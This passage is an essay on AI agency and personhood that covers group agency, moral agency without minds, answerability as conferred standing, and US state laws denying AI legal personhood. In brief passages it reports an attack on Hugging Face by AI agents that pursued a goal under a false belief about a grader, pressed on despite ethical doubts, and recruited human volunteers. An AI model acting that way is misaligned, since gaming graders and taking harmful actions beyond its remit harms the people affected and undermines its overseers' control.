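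A group is more than its members' opinions added together because its states must fit one another. List and Pettit illustrate this with a problem that legal scholars had found in courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain act and he did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
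|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers conflict, because the majority finds that the contract forbade the act and that the defendant did it, yet also that he isn't liable. If the judges vote only on liability, the court can't justify its decision with the majority's answers to the first two questions. If they vote on the first two questions and draw the conclusion, the court holds him liable although two of the three judges think he isn't, so the judges' views on liability don't explain the court's judgment.

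Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always turn the members' consistent views into complete and consistent group views if it treats every member alike and decides every question by the same rule. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes accept a conclusion most of its members reject. When its past decisions commit it to such a conclusion and it acts accordingly, its record is a better guide to what it will do than a survey of its members.

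The group still depends on its members, because the judges' votes on the first two questions, together with the procedure, fully determine the result. A spreadsheet could work out that result, but it isn't an agent, because it doesn't act on the result or notice when today's judgment contradicts last year's. The example shows that a group's judgments can differ from its members' judgments on the same question. To show that a particular company is an agent, we would also need to find that it keeps its judgments consistent and acts on them over time.

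Among groups, as among individuals, agency and legal personhood can occur separately. A gardening club that has never registered may have a constitution, keep minutes and stick to a policy that most of its members now regret. A shell company with no staff and no business is a legal person, but it hardly does anything.

List and Pettit thought that a group could also be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. They regarded personhood as a matter of performance. In their view, a person is an agent that can make commitments to others and be held to them, and a well-organised company can do both.

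Laukyte argues that if artificial systems meet the conditions under which we recognise group agents, it would be inconsistent to deny them similar rights just because they aren't human. The argument is fair but limited, because companies meet the condition about moral judgment with help from people. A board can understand that a factory will poison a river because its members can understand it. An AI system would need that understanding itself, or human officeholders to supply it, in which case it would resemble a company more than a new kind of agent.

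### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that agency does not require understanding. On their account, an agent interacts with its environment, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Their definition requires no mind, intentions or feelings. Their example is a search-and-rescue dog, which saves lives although it is only playing a game. They thought we could count the dog as the source of this good without holding it responsible.

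This definition separates accountability from responsibility. Floridi and Sanders suggested that if a program does harm, we can modify, disconnect or delete it without asking whether it deserves blame. Their approach keeps attention on the source of the harm even when no human intended it. But we also repair faulty brakes without holding them accountable. We can use the definition to identify what to examine and correct, while a person who has been wronged usually wants something more, such as an apology or compensation from whoever was at fault.

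Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, sets a higher standard but still doesn't require consciousness. If Tommy destroys Marvin's house, whether Tommy has done something morally wrong depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, whom we can also properly hold responsible. A six-year-old who takes his sister's birthday money might illustrate the difference, since we may think he did wrong without holding him fully responsible.

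Both kinds of moral agent must first be agents, which for Semler means they can act intentionally. A machine could meet the conditions in principle, but Semler argues that current systems meet none of them. They have no mental states, so they don't act intentionally, and they don't respond to moral reasons or have moral understanding.

Semler's thesis, from January 2025, denies that AI systems have mental states, even on the view that beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour. That denial has become harder to maintain since the attack on Hugging Face, which we can explain only by attributing to the AI agents a goal and a false belief about a grader. Semler's claim about moral reasons has held up better, since the agents' ethical doubts seldom stopped them. If these systems were agents, they were probably agents in Floridi and Sanders's sense but not yet in Semler's.

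Semler also thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to such systems, even if their answers are reliable, because this replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. Suppose a hospital lets a program choose which patient gets the last bed. Even if the program picks the patient a good doctor would have picked, nobody has weighed one patient's need against another's. The hospital's managers acted when they decided to use the program, so they can still answer for that decision. But they can't tell the other patient's family why that patient was turned away in favour of the first, because nobody made that choice for a reason.

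### Standing that others confer

Floridi, Sanders and Semler all ask what a system can do. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that this focus is mistaken because being answerable is a standing that people confer on one another. On his view, to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge what you say, penalise you for it and stop relying on you. Similarly, a football fan may see every foul more clearly than the referee but cannot award a free kick, because that power comes with the referee's position.

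When Nora's program writes "I'll book that for you", only people assess the sentence. Nora decides whether to rely on it, and she or the company answers for the result. A more capable program would write better sentences but still would not have made a promise. Fenoglio therefore holds that no test of a system's behaviour could show that it has this standing, but leaves open whether AI systems might acquire it under future institutions.

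This explains why a very capable system might not be answerable for anything. But people can also wrongly deny someone standing. Roman law denied it to enslaved people, and we can say this was unjust because of what they were capable of. The injustice would be hard to explain if standing depended only on what a practice conferred.

Fenoglio could reply that enslaved people did belong to the practice of making promises and holding one another to them, and that the law failed to acknowledge this. The reply is plausible, but it implies that we can partly observe standing by watching how participants treat one another. The AI agents in the Hugging Face incident recruited volunteers, assigned work and pressed one another to keep promises, with no human being on either side. The example is weak because a volunteer who broke a promise had little to lose. But it is closer to mutual assessment than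 anything between Nora and her program, and it suggests that people may not always do all the assessing.

Fenoglio also treats agency, in the sense of pursuing goals autonomously, as something people project onto language models. The argument about standing doesn't support this, because a spider has no standing in any practice of giving reasons, yet it walks across the floor by itself. Fenoglio's account concerns who can make promises and answer for them, which requires more than the ability to act.

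### State laws against AI personhood

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026) reports that four American states have passed laws saying an AI system can't be a legal person: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators have introduced such bills in twelve states altogether.

Idaho's statute, reproduced in Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, covers "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Under it, companies and towns already recognised as legal persons keep that status. The public debate in Idaho was mainly about environmentalism and animal rights, and AI was almost an afterthought. Tennessee's newer law covers only machines. According to FastDemocracy's summary, a "person" in the state's code doesn't include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, software, computer hardware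 or any type of machine.

Other bills have stalled. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action on it after 21 April. In Ohio, a bill to ban AI marriage was among eight AI bills still in committee late in 2026. The committee's chairman said none was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*.

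Sponsors most often worry that companies will blame their software. Cody Maynard, who proposed Oklahoma's bill, said in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that a company shouldn't be able to shift responsibility for a car crash onto AI. Others give religious reasons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that when someone asked Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered that only humans bear God's image.

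The laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no legal rights or duties. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. Under those states' laws, an AI system also cannot become someone's agent by first becoming a legal person. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law as a violation of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

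These laws don't settle whether AI systems can act. Idaho's law also denies personhood to dogs, which act when they dig for bones. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that two of the states with these laws, Idaho and Utah, have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. An embryo can't pursue a goal, so those two states weren't using agency as their test for personhood. The laws also don't determine whether a program's purchases bind its user, because the rules on electronic contracts attribute those purchases to people without treating the program as a person.

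Some of the bills also declare that AI systems are not conscious. The Regulatory Review notes that none of the bills provides for scientific review or expires unless renewed. A legislature can tell courts to treat AI systems as having no inner experience, but this doesn't determine whether they have any. If Semler is right that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, such a declaration wouldn't rule out moral agency even if it were correct.

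In *Ohio Seeks to Ban Human-AI Marriage*, Landymore quotes Claggett as wanting to prohibit AI systems "from ever being human in their agency". Claggett's examples are mostly about acting for other people, such as holding a power of attorney or making someone's medical and financial decisions as a spouse might. A statute can deny AI systems this authority, because authority to represent someone depends on law, but it can stop a program from making plans and carrying them out only by restricting what people may build or run.

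The enacted laws also leave open the indirect route that Bayern proposed. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites the appointment of robot chief executives as one reason for Tennessee's bill. But AI Frontiers notes that the exclusion laws don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. A program denied personhood in Tennessee might therefore still direct a company, which is a legal person. Ohio's bill would block this by barring AI systems from serving as directors, managers or officers.
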